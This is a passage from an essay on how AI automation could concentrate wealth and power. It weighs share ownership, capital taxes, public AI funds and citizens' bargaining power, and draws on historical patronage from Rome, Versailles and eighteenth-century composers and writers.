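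By their figures, ownership in the United States would start out unequal. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. The wealthiest 1% own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, and the bottom half own 1%. Housing makes up about half of what the bottom half own, and a modest house in Kansas City would contribute nothing to an economy of robot factories.

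Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The US coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all wealth earned the same return and wages disappeared, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

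Small savers also cannot buy into many of the fastest-growing companies, because those companies are private. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute the change largely to the growing importance of secret technology, which large investors can pay experts to examine but small savers cannot. They suggest that governments push fast-growing firms to list on the stock market and help small savers pool their money.

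OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet gone public in early October 2026, though Cameron (2026), in *Silicon Valley Socialism*, said their share offerings were getting closer. A listing would let anyone with savings buy shares, but at a price that already reflected years of growth. Stan (2026), in *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*, put OpenAI's value at $850 billion in June. The people who bought shares when the company was worth a hundredth of that would keep the gain. A listing also would not help the quarter of Americans who have no wealth to invest.

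### Taxing capital

Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, with especially high rates on large inheritances and perhaps a "baby bonus" for children who inherit little. They expect the tax to be hard to collect because investors can shift their wealth abroad faster when returns are higher. If machines return 5% a year, an investor who puts all her new money abroad needs about a decade to have twice as much there as at home, but only a year if they return 100%. Governments would therefore have to coordinate. They could tax land and natural resources without driving them abroad, but Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources provide only about 5% of total income.

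The economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the forecast and the tax. Albrecht (2026) argues in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* that labour's share of income falls to nothing only if machines can replace people perfectly at everything, or if owners find it worthwhile to keep adding machines forever. Suppose a robot loses 30% of its value each year, mostly because better models come out, and investors want a 3% annual return on top of that. The next robot must then earn 33% of its price each year, no matter how many robots there already are. If returns fall below that, investors stop adding robots, and capital's share of income might settle at 70% or 80%.

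This is a good objection to treating full automation as inevitable, but a weaker objection to spreading ownership. The table of Meade's figures shows that if capital took 70% of income and property were as concentrated as in 1959, the top 5% would already receive about half of all income.

Albrecht's objection to the tax matters most while people still have wages. Suppose investors refuse to build a machine unless it earns them 5% after tax. If the government takes half of all income from capital, a machine has to earn 10% before tax, so investors build fewer of them. Workers then have less equipment, and their wages fall. A worldwide tax would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of saving it. Albrecht adds that investment shrinks more when machines can easily replace people, which is also the condition that makes inequality grow.

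The result assumes that investors insist on a fixed return, which Albrecht uses as a benchmark rather than a factual claim. It also changes under full automation, because people would have no wages for a tax on capital to reduce. The tax would still slow growth, and Trammell and Patel think it would do so more than it does today, because growth would depend on saving. But it would give people with no property something to live on.

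A government could avoid taxing future investment by transferring existing shares once. But as Meade saw in 1964, investors will stop investing unless they believe the government will not do it again. They would probably believe that only if the first transfer were so large that the government did not need another, and a transfer that large would be very hard to carry out.

### Accounts, funds and government stakes

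The United States already gives children a small amount of property. Under a law passed in 2025, the government puts $1,000 into a "Trump Account" for each American child born from 2025 to 2028. The money is invested in funds that track American shares, and the child normally cannot withdraw it before the year they turn 18. Cirrone (2026), in *President celebrates automatic enrollment of 70 million Trump Accounts for children*, reported in October that the government had opened accounts for about 70 million children, though parents have to claim them. Ehsan (2026), in *26 Million Trump Accounts and 8 Billion Dollars Later*, gave a much lower count a week later. The White House's *Trump Accounts Top $9 Billion* (2026) reported that the accounts had passed $9 billion by 1 December.

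That is about $130 per child if there are 70 million accounts, or about $350 if there are 26 million. A child who receives the government's $1,000 at birth and earns 5% a year will have about $2,400 at 18, enough to produce $120 a year. The accounts matter more as a precedent than as a source of income. Ehsan notes that one donor's gift supplied the first money for millions of them. The donor acted as a patron, but the children now own the money and do not have to please him to keep it.

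OpenAI prefers a public fund, which it proposed in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026), a set of policy ideas. According to Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would invest in AI companies and in businesses that use AI, and could pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and the companies to decide how to finance the fund.

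In July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was reportedly suggesting that leading AI companies each give the US government 5% of their shares (Financial Times, cited in Moon, 2026). At OpenAI's June valuation, its 5% would be worth $42.5 billion, or about $125 for each American.

A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares that would go into a sovereign wealth fund. His office announced it in June in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. Newsday reported that seven commissioners, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would run the fund and use its shareholder votes to block harmful decisions. The fund would pay out 5% of its value each year, or just over $1,000 per person.

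Stanciuc (2026), in *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*, reported that 69% of people surveyed supported making AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. But Mollenkamp (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*, judged Sanders's bill to require this unlikely to become law.

Even the Sanders fund would be small compared with the loss of most wages. Its $7 trillion comes to about $20,000 per person. The fund would have to be about 40 times as large to pay everyone $40,000 a year, as in the previous section's example. If automation multiplied the value of the shares by ten, each person would receive about $10,000 a year.

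President Trump has favoured direct government stakes. Stan reported in June that the Trump administration had already taken stakes in Intel and IBM, and that Trump planned to discuss giving Americans equity in AI companies, although no legal mechanism for doing so existed. A stake held by the Treasury pays citizens nothing unless the government decides to pass the money on. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) nevertheless defend government stakes in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, citing what they call civic dividends, which they think critics overlook.

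Public ownership could also lead the government to regulate companies less strictly. If a safety rule would reduce a company's value by $10 billion, a government that owned half the company would lose $5 billion by adopting it. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that AI companies may want the government as a shareholder partly to protect themselves from regulation. Cameron opposes an AI wealth fund for another reason, arguing that technology companies are very different from the industries behind funds such as Alaska's and Norway's.

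Trammell and Patel point out that if people wanted only equal incomes, the state could own all the capital and share out the proceeds. Private ownership would be worth keeping mainly because it spreads power. By that standard, individual accounts are better than a fund. A simple majority in Congress could redirect a fund's dividends to the army, and citizens would be in Nestor's position, with an expectation but no property right. To take shares from millions of accounts, the government would have to compensate the owners or persuade the courts that it didn't have to.

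A public fund would still have more say over companies than millions of small savers, because index fund managers usually vote on the savers' behalf. The public's influence through the fund would depend largely on whether its commissioners answered to the public or to the president who chose them.

### If people sell

Individual owners can sell their shares, a weakness that a public fund avoids. Some would need cash for an emergency, and others would gamble, fall for a fraud or accept too low a price. In some of the voucher schemes that gave citizens shares in state companies after communism, many people sold theirs quickly.

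People who depended on their dividends would have better reasons to hold on to their shares than people who also had jobs. But a few mistakes each year would add up, because nobody could earn the shares back. If 1% of the remaining owners lost their shares each year, about 40% of the original owners would have none after 50 years. They would then need patrons, and the people who had bought their shares would be rich enough to take on that role.

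Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might have to limit how fast people can spend their assets. Suppose a woman owns $800,000 of shares that return 5% a year. If the law lets her spend no more than $40,000 a year, her holding never shrinks. A complete ban on selling would protect her in much the same way and also stop a creditor or an abusive relative from forcing her to sell.

Such a ban would remove some of the independence that Meade valued. The owner he described could defy the people who paid him because he could live on his capital for a time. An owner who cannot sell her shares can live only on the dividends, and she loses that income if the company stops paying them, perhaps under government pressure. She also cannot punish bad managers by selling, so she has to rely on her vote, if her shares carry one.

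A less drastic rule would let people exchange shares but not cash them in. Someone who distrusted one company could move her money to another, and managers would still have to worry about keeping investors. Workers who change the investments in their retirement accounts already do this, and few of them would say the money is not theirs.

People can own something that they may not sell. A citizen cannot sell her vote, and the ban protects her from anyone rich enough to buy it. Whether she really owns a share that she cannot sell depends on how much control she keeps over it. If she can choose her investments, vote her shares, leave them to her children and go to court when someone interferes, she has real ownership without the power to sell. If an official agency chooses the investments, casts the votes and sets the dividend, she owns the share in name only and in practice receives a basic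 income.

Restrictions on sale would not prevent every kind of loss. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that human owners could lose their capital to AI systems that understand the economy better than they do.

A single grant would also fail to provide for people born later. A child whose parents had lost their shares, or who had many siblings, would start with little or nothing. Meade's inheritance tax and Trammell and Patel's baby bonus could give each generation new property, but only while legislatures kept them going. Even if courts protected the shares that people already had, they could not protect shares that a child had never received.

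## The case that both fail unless people keep power of their own

A court can rule that a woman owns her shares, but the ruling protects her only if clerks correct the register, police act against anyone who defies the court, and the government obeys judgments it dislikes. Her pension depends on the same people, and also on a legislature that could repeal it. Some writers therefore regard benefits and property titles as the same kind of promise. They expect powerful people to keep such promises only while those people have more to lose by breaking them than by keeping them.

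A government risks more by seizing property than by withdrawing patronage, because seizing one person's shares alarms everyone else who owns some, including the rich. But it could take wealth from small owners without alarming large ones, for example by charging a heavy annual fee on every account worth less than $1 million. The small owners would then need some way to make the government regret it.

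### Why elites extended the vote

Britain's ruling elite extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, although the new voters were likely to want higher taxes on the rich. Taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% by 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that the elite extended the vote to prevent a revolution.

In their model, a rich elite rules a poor majority. A revolution would always succeed, but in most years it would destroy everything worth taking, so the poor do not attempt one. Occasionally, perhaps during a war or a slump, a revolution would destroy only part of the country's wealth, and the poor could gain by seizing the rest. The elite can offer them money in those years, but the poor know that it will have no reason to keep paying once the danger passes.

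Suppose taxes can raise at most $10,000 a year for each poor person, because the rich would hide their income from heavier ones. A revolution in a dangerous year would make each poor person $6,000 a year richer, or $60,000 over ten years. If one year in ten is dangerous, an elite that keeps power will pay each poor person $10,000 this year and an average of $1,000 in each of the next nine, or $19,000 in total, so the poor would do better by revolting. If they get the vote instead, they can set the taxes themselves every year and collect $100,000. The elite would lose a lot of money this way, but less than in a revolution, which would take everything it has.

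In the model, a poor population that is always ready to revolt may also never get the vote. If revolt were a threat in nine years out of ten, the elite's payments would come to about $91,000 over the decade, and the poor could rely on them without any say in government. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why nineteenth-century Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, created a welfare state.

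Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* points out that the 1848 revolutions in France and parts of Germany were followed by democratic reforms in Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands. Fear of revolt could explain those reforms, but so could the spread of democratic ideas. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class probably helped too, especially in winning women the vote. The more values mattered, the safer the vote should be once the threat of revolt has gone.

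The model cannot settle that question because it assumes the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson defend this assumption by arguing that people are harder to exclude once they have votes and parties. But their *Theory of Political Transitions* mentions many coups in Latin America that aimed specifically to reduce redistribution.

### When machines do the policing

The elite's side of the bargain fits in one line. Selfish owners who act together will pay for support as long as

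*T* < *p* × *L*

where *T* is the yearly cost of the payments, *p* is the chance that refusing to pay would bring a successful revolt that year, and *L* is what the owners would lose in one. Take a country of 100 million people whose machines belong to a few owners and are worth $10 trillion. If *p* is 10%, the owners will pay up to $1 trillion a year, or $10,000 per person. If *p* falls to 1%, they will pay up to $1,000 per person, and if it falls to 0.1%, no more than $100.

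Automated police and armies would lower *p*. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how human soldiers and police officers can restrain a government by refusing orders, or by overthrowing it if it badly mistreats the people they come from. Machines that simply obeyed would do neither. Governments could also use AI to find the organisers of a protest before a crowd gathered. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) cites research finding that local governments in China responded to unrest by buying facial-recognition systems, and that these systems reduced unrest.

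Weapons have shifted the balance of power between rulers and ruled before. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine give the example of bronze and iron in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays. Bronze made effective weapons but was scarce, so a small elite in chariots dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population, and power and wealth became less concentrated. An army of expensive robots would have the same effect as bronze. Cheap drones might have the effect of iron if ordinary people could get them, but Drago and Laine think drones could instead leave armed uprisings with no chance against the state.

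Growth, however, raises the limit on payments, because richer owners have more to lose. If automation made the machines in the example ten times as valuable and cut *p* from 10% to 1%, the owners would still pay up to $1 trillion. The limit falls only if automated policing reduces the chance of revolt faster than automated production raises the owners' wealth. The formula also leaves out goodwill, habit and the rules that owners enforce on one another, so it describes the least people could expect rather than what they would probably get.

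For workers, the years before full automation resemble the dangerous year in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. They can still strike and revolt, but they may soon lose both threats for good. A promise of generous payments later would be worth little, since nobody would have to keep it. They would do better to use their strength now to get something that is hard to take back.

### The intelligence curse

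Drago and Laine think that powerful organisations care about people because people bring in money, as workers and taxpayers, and can threaten those in charge, by voting or revolting. Technology companies, for example, do their employees' laundry because the employees could leave for a competitor. The "intelligence curse" is what happens when AI brings in the money instead. The name comes from the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have poorer citizens than countries with more varied economies.

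The argument begins with a change in where governments get their revenue. Taxes on companies provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. As AI replaces workers, taxes on AI companies and their customers would replace taxes on wages. If these taxes came to provide a share of revenue like oil's in those two countries, Drago and Laine would take it as a sign that the curse had begun.

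If machines did all the work, governments would stop earning a return on the people they educate. Suppose a government now spends $150,000 on a girl's schooling and collects $400,000 in tax over her career. It would then spend the same amount and collect nothing. Her parents might still want a human teacher, but that would not give the government a financial reason to pay for one.

Spending on people would fall next, partly because countries compete. A government that taxed its AI companies heavily to pay a basic income could fall behind one that let them spend the money on data centres. The cuts would leave people with less schooling and money, which would make it harder for them to organise against further cuts.

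Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil. Oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries, and the wells need workers. AI keeps improving and could eventually run its own supply chain. Norway avoided the resource curse, but it had a stable democracy and an honest civil service before it found oil.

The argument's weakest step is the inference that spending will fall if it brings no financial return. Governments already pay for hospices and parks, which earn them little or nothing, because voters want them. Drago and Laine accept that culture and institutions can resist financial incentives for a long time, but they argue that incentives shape societies in the long run and doubt that laws alone would withstand them.

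They propose three remedies, which they call avert, diffuse and democratise. Averting means defending against AI-related disasters, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and monitoring sewage for new diseases. This is partly to protect liberty, because a disaster would give governments an excuse to put all advanced AI under central control. Diffusing means getting AI to as many people as possible, first as tools that make workers more productive and later as systems that serve individual users. Democratising means tying institutions more closely to the people they serve.

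Drago and Laine want the period in which people and AI work best together to last as long as possible. This would give workers time to build savings and skills, and voters time to respond before they lose their leverage. In 2025 Drago and Laine expected the period to last at least a few years, but AI agents have since improved so much on the Remote Labor Index that it may be short. Better tools also cannot preserve a worker's bargaining power under full automation, when a person using an AI produces no more than the AI would alone.

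### Institutions that need people

Institutions could stop serving people without anyone planning it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting, choosing what to buy or going on strike, and partly because institutions cannot run without people. A café sells coffee to a bus driver because she has wages, which she earns because somebody needs a bus driver. A state that needs educated workers and willing soldiers has to provide schools and keep soldiers loyal, even if its rulers care about neither. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate this second influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

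Proponents of this view also think that using one institution to repair another can make things worse. Suppose wages collapse and the state replaces them with a basic income. People then depend entirely on the state instead of on employers, while the state no longer depends on them for taxes. The payment solves their shortage of money but gives officials leverage over them.

Competition would push even well-meaning leaders in this direction. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one whose AI made decisions faster, and a country that kept human officers might fear an enemy that had replaced its officers with AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. But they expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies and governments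 will gain more by evading them as AI becomes more valuable. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent the whole process.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in accounts like this one, each loss of human influence leads to another and nobody fights back. Historically, people have organised against technologies that threatened them, and Jedlička expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the most capable systems exist, because people will see them coming. This is a good reason to doubt that human influence would decline smoothly. It is less reassuring about how the conflict would end, because people who waited until they had lost their jobs could no longer strike.

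Carvalho, an Oxford economist, describes an outcome he considers a "tail risk", meaning unlikely but disastrous. He agrees with Acemoglu and Robinson that European elites shared wealth and power to avoid unrest, and adds that they also needed healthy, educated workers. Even a feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food and a steward to run his estate. An owner of capable robots would need neither, so he would have no material reason to support a basic income and might want to undo public education and pensions.

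Such an owner might also become hard to tax. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory. Today it sells cars, pays its workers and buys food and clothes, and the government taxes each of these transactions. If the family converted the factory to make robots that farmed its land, sewed its clothes and cleaned its house, it would sell nothing and pay nobody, so the government would have no transactions to tax. The government could still tax the land or the factory, but only by sending someone to collect from a family that no longer needed customers or employees. Few families could become this self-sufficient soon, since robots need chips and metals from all over the world.

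Carvalho's remedies are meant to keep power from concentrating before this can happen. He wants competition authorities to consider how much of the economy a person controls, as well as the prices consumers pay. Someone who owns 51% of a company that owns 51% of another can control both, although he gets only 26% of the second company's profits. Carvalho also wants democracies outside the United States to build their own AI systems, so that American companies can't cut off the machines that do those countries' work.

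### What people could keep

If promises are safe only while people can punish those who break them, they need to keep something that others would miss or fear. They could keep some useful work, even if a machine could do it more cheaply. A country could require human officers to approve any use of force against citizens, and human judges to decide criminal cases. An officer who could refuse to fire on a crowd would protect millions of people who had no work. But the rule would have to survive rulers who wanted faster or more obedient forces. Trammell and Patel consider it "hopeless" to try to keep labour essential to production forever, though keeping a few thousand people in the chain of command would cost far less than keeping everyone employed.

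A country could also make votes harder to take away or ignore. Its constitution can require a very large majority for any change to voting rights. Carvalho proposes choosing some legislators and minor officials by lot, as ancient Athens did, so that rich donors could not pick them in advance. People chosen this way would probably know less about government than career politicians, but he expects AI to make expertise less important. Both reforms would make it harder for anyone to gain control of the automated police legally, but neither would help if those who controlled the police ignored the legislature.

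People could also keep their own access to AI and machines. Drago and Laine want AI that runs locally, that small businesses can adapt to their own knowledge, and that is loyal to its user. A more ambitious version would give everyone a right to a share of computing power and automated production. A village with its own solar panels, robots and land could feed itself if the government stopped its payments. Renting the same services from a large company would be much less secure, because the company could cut off a customer who caused trouble.

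In Clark, Golder and Golder's model of protest, machines that let a village live without the government would raise *E*, the value to a citizen of withdrawing. They would raise *L*, what the government loses when she withdraws, only if the government wanted something the village produced. Otherwise the government could do without the villagers, and it might want their land.

Trammell and Ho's off switch addresses this weakness. Each citizen would own some valuable equipment, perhaps part of a power station or a robot factory, fitted with a device that let her redirect it, shut it down or destroy it. A government that cut people's income would risk losing the output of their machines. One person's switch would matter little, so owners would have to act together, as strikers do.

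Trammell and Ho present the idea as an extreme case to show what direct control would involve. They also give a reason for the state to provide the switches rather than leave people to buy them. Each switch would help protect people who did not own one, just as the American founders thought an armed citizen protected his neighbours from oppression. People who considered only their own safety would therefore buy too few.

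The switches could be dangerous. An enemy or a criminal who learned to operate thousands of them could black out a city, and a hospital could lose its power because of a quarrel over taxes. The switches could also give citizens less leverage as the economy grew. Suppose citizens owned 30% of a country's machines and spent all the income, while the other owners reinvested theirs and doubled their machines every year. After five years, the citizens would own just over 1% of the machines, and switching them off would hardly slow the economy. To keep their leverage, citizens would have to reinvest a large part of their income.

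### The power to destroy

Trammell and Patel think that people might not need to be useful to have power. In their view, a group can have real power either because production needs it or because it can cause enough destruction. AI may spread destructive power even as it makes workers unnecessary. They imagine a disgruntled worker who threatens to release a virus unless rich people pay him $100,000 a year. The law forbids this, but they regard the law as a political choice, and they use the example to show that people can lose their economic value without becoming powerless.

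Trammell and Patel compare power to physical fitness. People once stayed fit because their work was physical. When that changed, they began exercising in gyms rather than returning to farm work. Similarly, a society could deliberately create sources of popular power to replace those that work used to provide. Trammell and Patel hope people would have enough power to demand a say in laws and the distribution of resources, but not enough "to bring the world to its knees", though they do not say how to create such power.

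It would be very hard to find a weapon that met this description and millions of people could safely hold. If a million people could each release a deadly virus, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any given year, the chance that at least one would do it that year is about 63%. Strikes are much safer, because one angry worker who walks out does little damage and can come back the next day.

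Widespread destructive power would also give governments a strong reason to watch everyone. Drago and Laine quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal that, in a world where ordinary people could cause mass destruction, everybody would wear a "freedom tag", a device around the neck that sends video and sound to a monitoring system. Most voters would probably prefer some surveillance to a constant risk of plague, but a government that can watch everyone can prevent strikes and protests as easily as attacks. An off switch is less frightening because it affects only its owner's machines, but this also limits what people can gain by threatening to use it.

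### Support for people who threaten nobody

The main objection to this argument is that governments already support many people who cannot threaten anyone. Trammell and Ho point to the destitute, the disabled and pensioners. A man with a severe disability may never have worked, paid income tax or joined a protest. If governments paid only those who could hurt them, he would get nothing.

Defenders of the argument can reply that he lives among voters who work. His sister pays taxes and could strike, and she votes for parties that promise to look after him. He benefits from the bargaining power of voters like her but has none of his own. Under full automation, his sister would have no more leverage than he does.

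She would still have her vote, so the disagreement is about whether elections can still influence governments when most voters have no other bargaining power. If the vote depends on the threat of strikes and revolt, today's support for disabled people is weak evidence of what would happen once those threats disappear. Support could continue for everyone if the vote now rests mainly on law, habit and shared values. Both explanations fit today's democracies, where most working-age adults have jobs. Oil states are a somewhat better test because their governments can fund themselves without taxing their citizens.

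## Whether living on a patron costs people their political voice

People have depended on the favour of richer people since ancient times, and some of them could vote. In the Roman Republic, a poor citizen could become the client of a rich one. The client called at his patron's house early in the morning, walked with him to the Forum to make him look important, and supported him and his friends at elections. In return he could expect help in court, an occasional dinner and small gifts of food or money.

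Until 139 BC, Roman voters told an official their choice aloud, so a patron could easily find out how his clients had voted. A law of that year introduced written ballots for elections. Cicero complained in *On the Laws* that the ballot had destroyed the influence of the aristocracy, and proposed that voters keep the ballot but show it to leading citizens. Historians disagree about how many votes patrons ever controlled. P. A. Brunt thought they controlled few, partly because a Roman could have several patrons who wanted different things.

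In AD 14, the emperor Tiberius moved the election of magistrates from the popular assemblies to the Senate. Rich Romans still liked to have a crowd of clients at the door, but they no longer needed the votes that clients used to trade for their help. About a century later, the poet Juvenal described a patron who drank fine wine and served his clients wine too rough to soak wool in. Juvenal was a satirist, so his poem is not reliable evidence of how patrons behaved.

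### Lords and shopkeepers

In Book III of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith explains how European lords came to command crowds of dependants and how they lost them. A great landowner in a country without trade had more grain and meat than he could eat and nothing to exchange the rest for, so he fed people with it. They gave him nothing of equal value in return, so they had to obey him.

His tenants were no freer. In the Scottish Highlands, a family might pay a sheep or half a crown a year for land that fed it, and the landlord could evict the family whenever he liked. The low rent was in effect a gift, and tenants had to stay in the landlord's favor to keep it. Cameron of Lochiel, a Highland gentleman whose rents never exceeded £500 a year, took 800 of his people into the rebellion of 1745.

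Trade gave the lords something else to buy. Smith imagines a lord who spends the price of feeding a thousand men for a year on a pair of diamond buckles. His money still supports many people, including miners, merchants and jewellers, but it provides only a small part of each one's living. A man with £10,000 a year, who could once have had a thousand families at his command, could command only about ten footmen in Smith's day.

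Suppose a jeweller has 200 rich customers who each spend the same amount. If one of them tells him how to vote, he can refuse and lose half a per cent of his income. A retainer who refuses the same order from his patron loses his food and lodging. The jeweller may depend on the rich as a group just as much as the retainer does, but his customers would have to act together to control him.

Workers in Alex Imas's relational sector would be in the jeweller's position if they had enough customers. But in Smith's account, once landowners had better uses for their money, they dismissed their retainers and evicted the tenants they didn't need to work the land. The farmers who stayed became independent because they were useful. Landlords wanted higher rents, and farmers would agree to pay them only in return for leases long enough to recover what they spent on improving the land.

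In an automated economy, machines could make jewelled buckles and work the farms. An owner who lost interest in his dependants could then drop them without giving jewellers any business or farmers any prospect of a lease.

### Rich courtiers

People can also be rich and still depend on a patron. In her 2026 essay *After Work, We'll Have Each Other*, Clara Collier looks for past societies that resemble a world without work, starting with the royal courts of the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries. Courtiers did not work for pay, and they got more land or lucrative posts through people they knew.

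Her main source is the duke of Saint-Simon, who lived at Versailles under Louis XIV. He spent much of his life in disputes about rank, such as one over what magistrates could wear on their heads in front of dukes. Courtiers went to the theatre to see who else was there and whether anyone's clothes showed support for a faction.

The sociologist Norbert Elias explained in *The Court Society* why people with their own estates lived like this. The king controlled offices, pensions and precedence. Keeping up appearances at court was so expensive that many nobles needed his money, and even those who didn't could lose their standing if he ignored them. Some of his most valuable favours cost him nothing, such as letting a nobleman hold the candlestick while he undressed for bed. According to Saint-Simon, Louis noticed who stayed away from court and, when asked for a favour for an absent nobleman,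 would answer that he never saw the man.

French nobles fought the crown in a civil war between 1648 and 1653. Later they mostly competed with each other for Louis XIV's attention, although his larger army also discouraged rebellion. Saint-Simon despised the king, but he put his complaints in memoirs that weren't published until after his own death.

Equal dividends would protect people from hunger, but not from this kind of dependence, because more income for everyone does not create more places at the top. A ruler or a billionaire who controlled those places could still make comfortable people compete to please him. Collier warns against treating Versailles as the natural result of life without work, since its nobles were born into centuries-old feudal customs.

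She also doubts that close personal ties make people politically strong. In the 1950s, Italian Americans in Boston's West End spent most of their free time with relatives and childhood friends. They distrusted anyone who tried to lead them and repeatedly failed to organise when the city decided to demolish their neighbourhood.

### One prince or many buyers

Musicians' careers show more clearly what changes when a person moves from one patron to many customers. Joseph Haydn joined the household of the Esterházys, a rich Hungarian noble family, in 1761. His contract, reproduced in Schweitzer Online's *Chapter III. Eisenstadt-1761-1766*, required him to keep his compositions for the prince's "absolute use" and to write nothing for anyone else without permission. He also had to ask in the antechamber twice a day whether the prince wanted music, and to avoid vulgarity in eating, drinking and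 conversation, as Weeks (2013) notes in *… 1 pig, firewood, and forage for two horses*. A new contract in 1779 was less strict, and Haydn eventually became one of the family's best-paid employees.

The prince died in 1790, and according to Lamkin, his successor stopped employing the musicians at Eszterháza, the family's palace. Haydn, who was famous by then, left for London. He wrote to a friend from there that his prince had been kind, but that he had sometimes been at the mercy of mean-spirited people. He told her that he was working harder than ever, but that knowing he was nobody's servant made up for it.

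The economist F. M. Scherer (2001), in *The Evolution of Free-Lance Music Composition, 1650–1900*, traced how 645 composers born between 1650 and 1849 earned their living. He counted them as freelance only if they regularly wrote for publishers, impresarios, or concerts whose takings they would share. Opera composers had sold their work this way since the seventeenth century. Among the others, 7 of the 94 born before 1700 did much freelance composing, compared with 50 of the 101 born after 1799. Employment by courts and churches declined over the same period, as more middle-class families bought sheet music and concert tickets.

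Scherer took his names from a 1996 catalogue of recorded music, so the sample leaves out forgotten composers, including freelancers who failed early. Even some famous composers did badly in the market. Antonio Vivaldi ran up debts of 60 times his annual salary by staging operas and died destitute in Vienna. George Frideric Handel moved between riches and near-ruin, but an annuity from the royal family, worth about 20 times a building craftsman's pay, helped him through the bad years.

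Wolfgang Mozart also remained partly dependent on patronage. In 1781 he quit the service of the archbishop of Salzburg, whose household had seated him with the valets and cooks at meals. Scherer cites one estimate that he earned about 2,500 florins a year in Vienna, including 800 from a post the emperor gave him that required little work. When war with the Ottomans began in 1788, people in Vienna had less to spend and went to fewer concerts.

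A musician could also gain some freedom by finding another patron. Germany had about 300 principalities after 1648, and Roland Vaubel argues in *The Role of Competition in the Rise of Baroque and Renaissance Music* (2005) that their princes had to compete for good composers. Famous Italian and German court composers stayed with each court for an average of seven to eight years, while their French counterparts, who had only one royal court to serve, stayed for about 31. The comparison covers ten Italians, five Germans and three Frenchmen, and a short stay could also mean that the court had dismissed the composer. One court dismissed Georg Philipp Telemann to save money, and he later wrote that anyone who wanted lifelong security should live in a republic. A patron could also obstruct a musician who wanted to leave. When Johann Sebastian Bach insisted on taking a better job in 1717, the duke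 of Weimar jailed him for about a month.

Patrons gave musicians security and resources that the market often could not. Davis writes in *The Orchestra under Clemens Wenzeslaus* that late eighteenth-century court musicians led fairly secure lives and that court composers escaped most of the difficulties of open competition. Haydn had an orchestra to try out his ideas with, something no freelancer could afford. Vaubel adds that composers struggled to earn a living from their music because weak copyright let anyone copy it, whereas a painter could withhold a picture until the buyer paid.

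Writers' careers bear more directly on political speech. In 1747, Samuel Johnson dedicated the plan of his English dictionary to Lord Chesterfield, who gave him £10 and then took little interest. A group of booksellers paid Johnson £1,575 to write the dictionary. When Chesterfield praised it in print shortly before it appeared in 1755, the booksellers' money left Johnson free to send the earl an insulting letter, which described a patron as someone who watches a man struggle in the water and then "encumbers him with help" once he reaches land. In 1762 Johnson accepted a pension of £300 a year from the king, and in the 1770s he wrote pamphlets defending the government. He had long held similar views and may well have believed what he wrote, but readers could no longer be sure that he did.

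Patrons sometimes made political dissent possible. AIER, an American free-market research institute, notes that the philosopher John Locke owed much of his professional success to Lord Shaftesbury. Shaftesbury led the opposition to Charles II, and Locke could develop ideas in his household that the king would not have paid for. After Shaftesbury fled the country and died, Locke left for Holland. When a society has several patrons who disagree, their clients can express different opinions, although each client may have to share his own patron's.

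AIER sees websites such as Patreon as a new form of patronage in which many people each give a little. The economist Steve Keen raised more than $8,000 a month this way after leaving academia, and no single subscriber could tell him what to write. But all the money passes through a few companies. *Creativity, Capitalized*, in Issues in Science and Technology, compares their chief executives and boards with the popes and archdukes who once paid for art. A company that closed Keen's account could cut him off from all his subscribers at once.

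### Too dependent to vote

For centuries, English law dealt with dependent voters by denying them the vote. From 1430, a man needed freehold land worth 40 shillings a year to vote in a county election. William Blackstone expected people without property to vote as others told them to, so he thought that letting them vote would in effect give extra votes to the rich men who controlled them.

Parliament applied a similar rule to people on public support. The Reform Act of 1832 barred men from voting in the boroughs if they had received poor relief in the past year. Parliament extended the bar to the counties in 1867 and kept it until 1918. A labourer who took parish relief during a hard winter could therefore lose his say in how the parish treated him.

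In 1861 John Stuart Mill gave the rule a new justification, different from that of Blackstone, who had feared that dependent voters would obey the rich. Mill feared that they would tax the rich, and argued that a man who could not support himself had no right to help himself to other people's money by voting.

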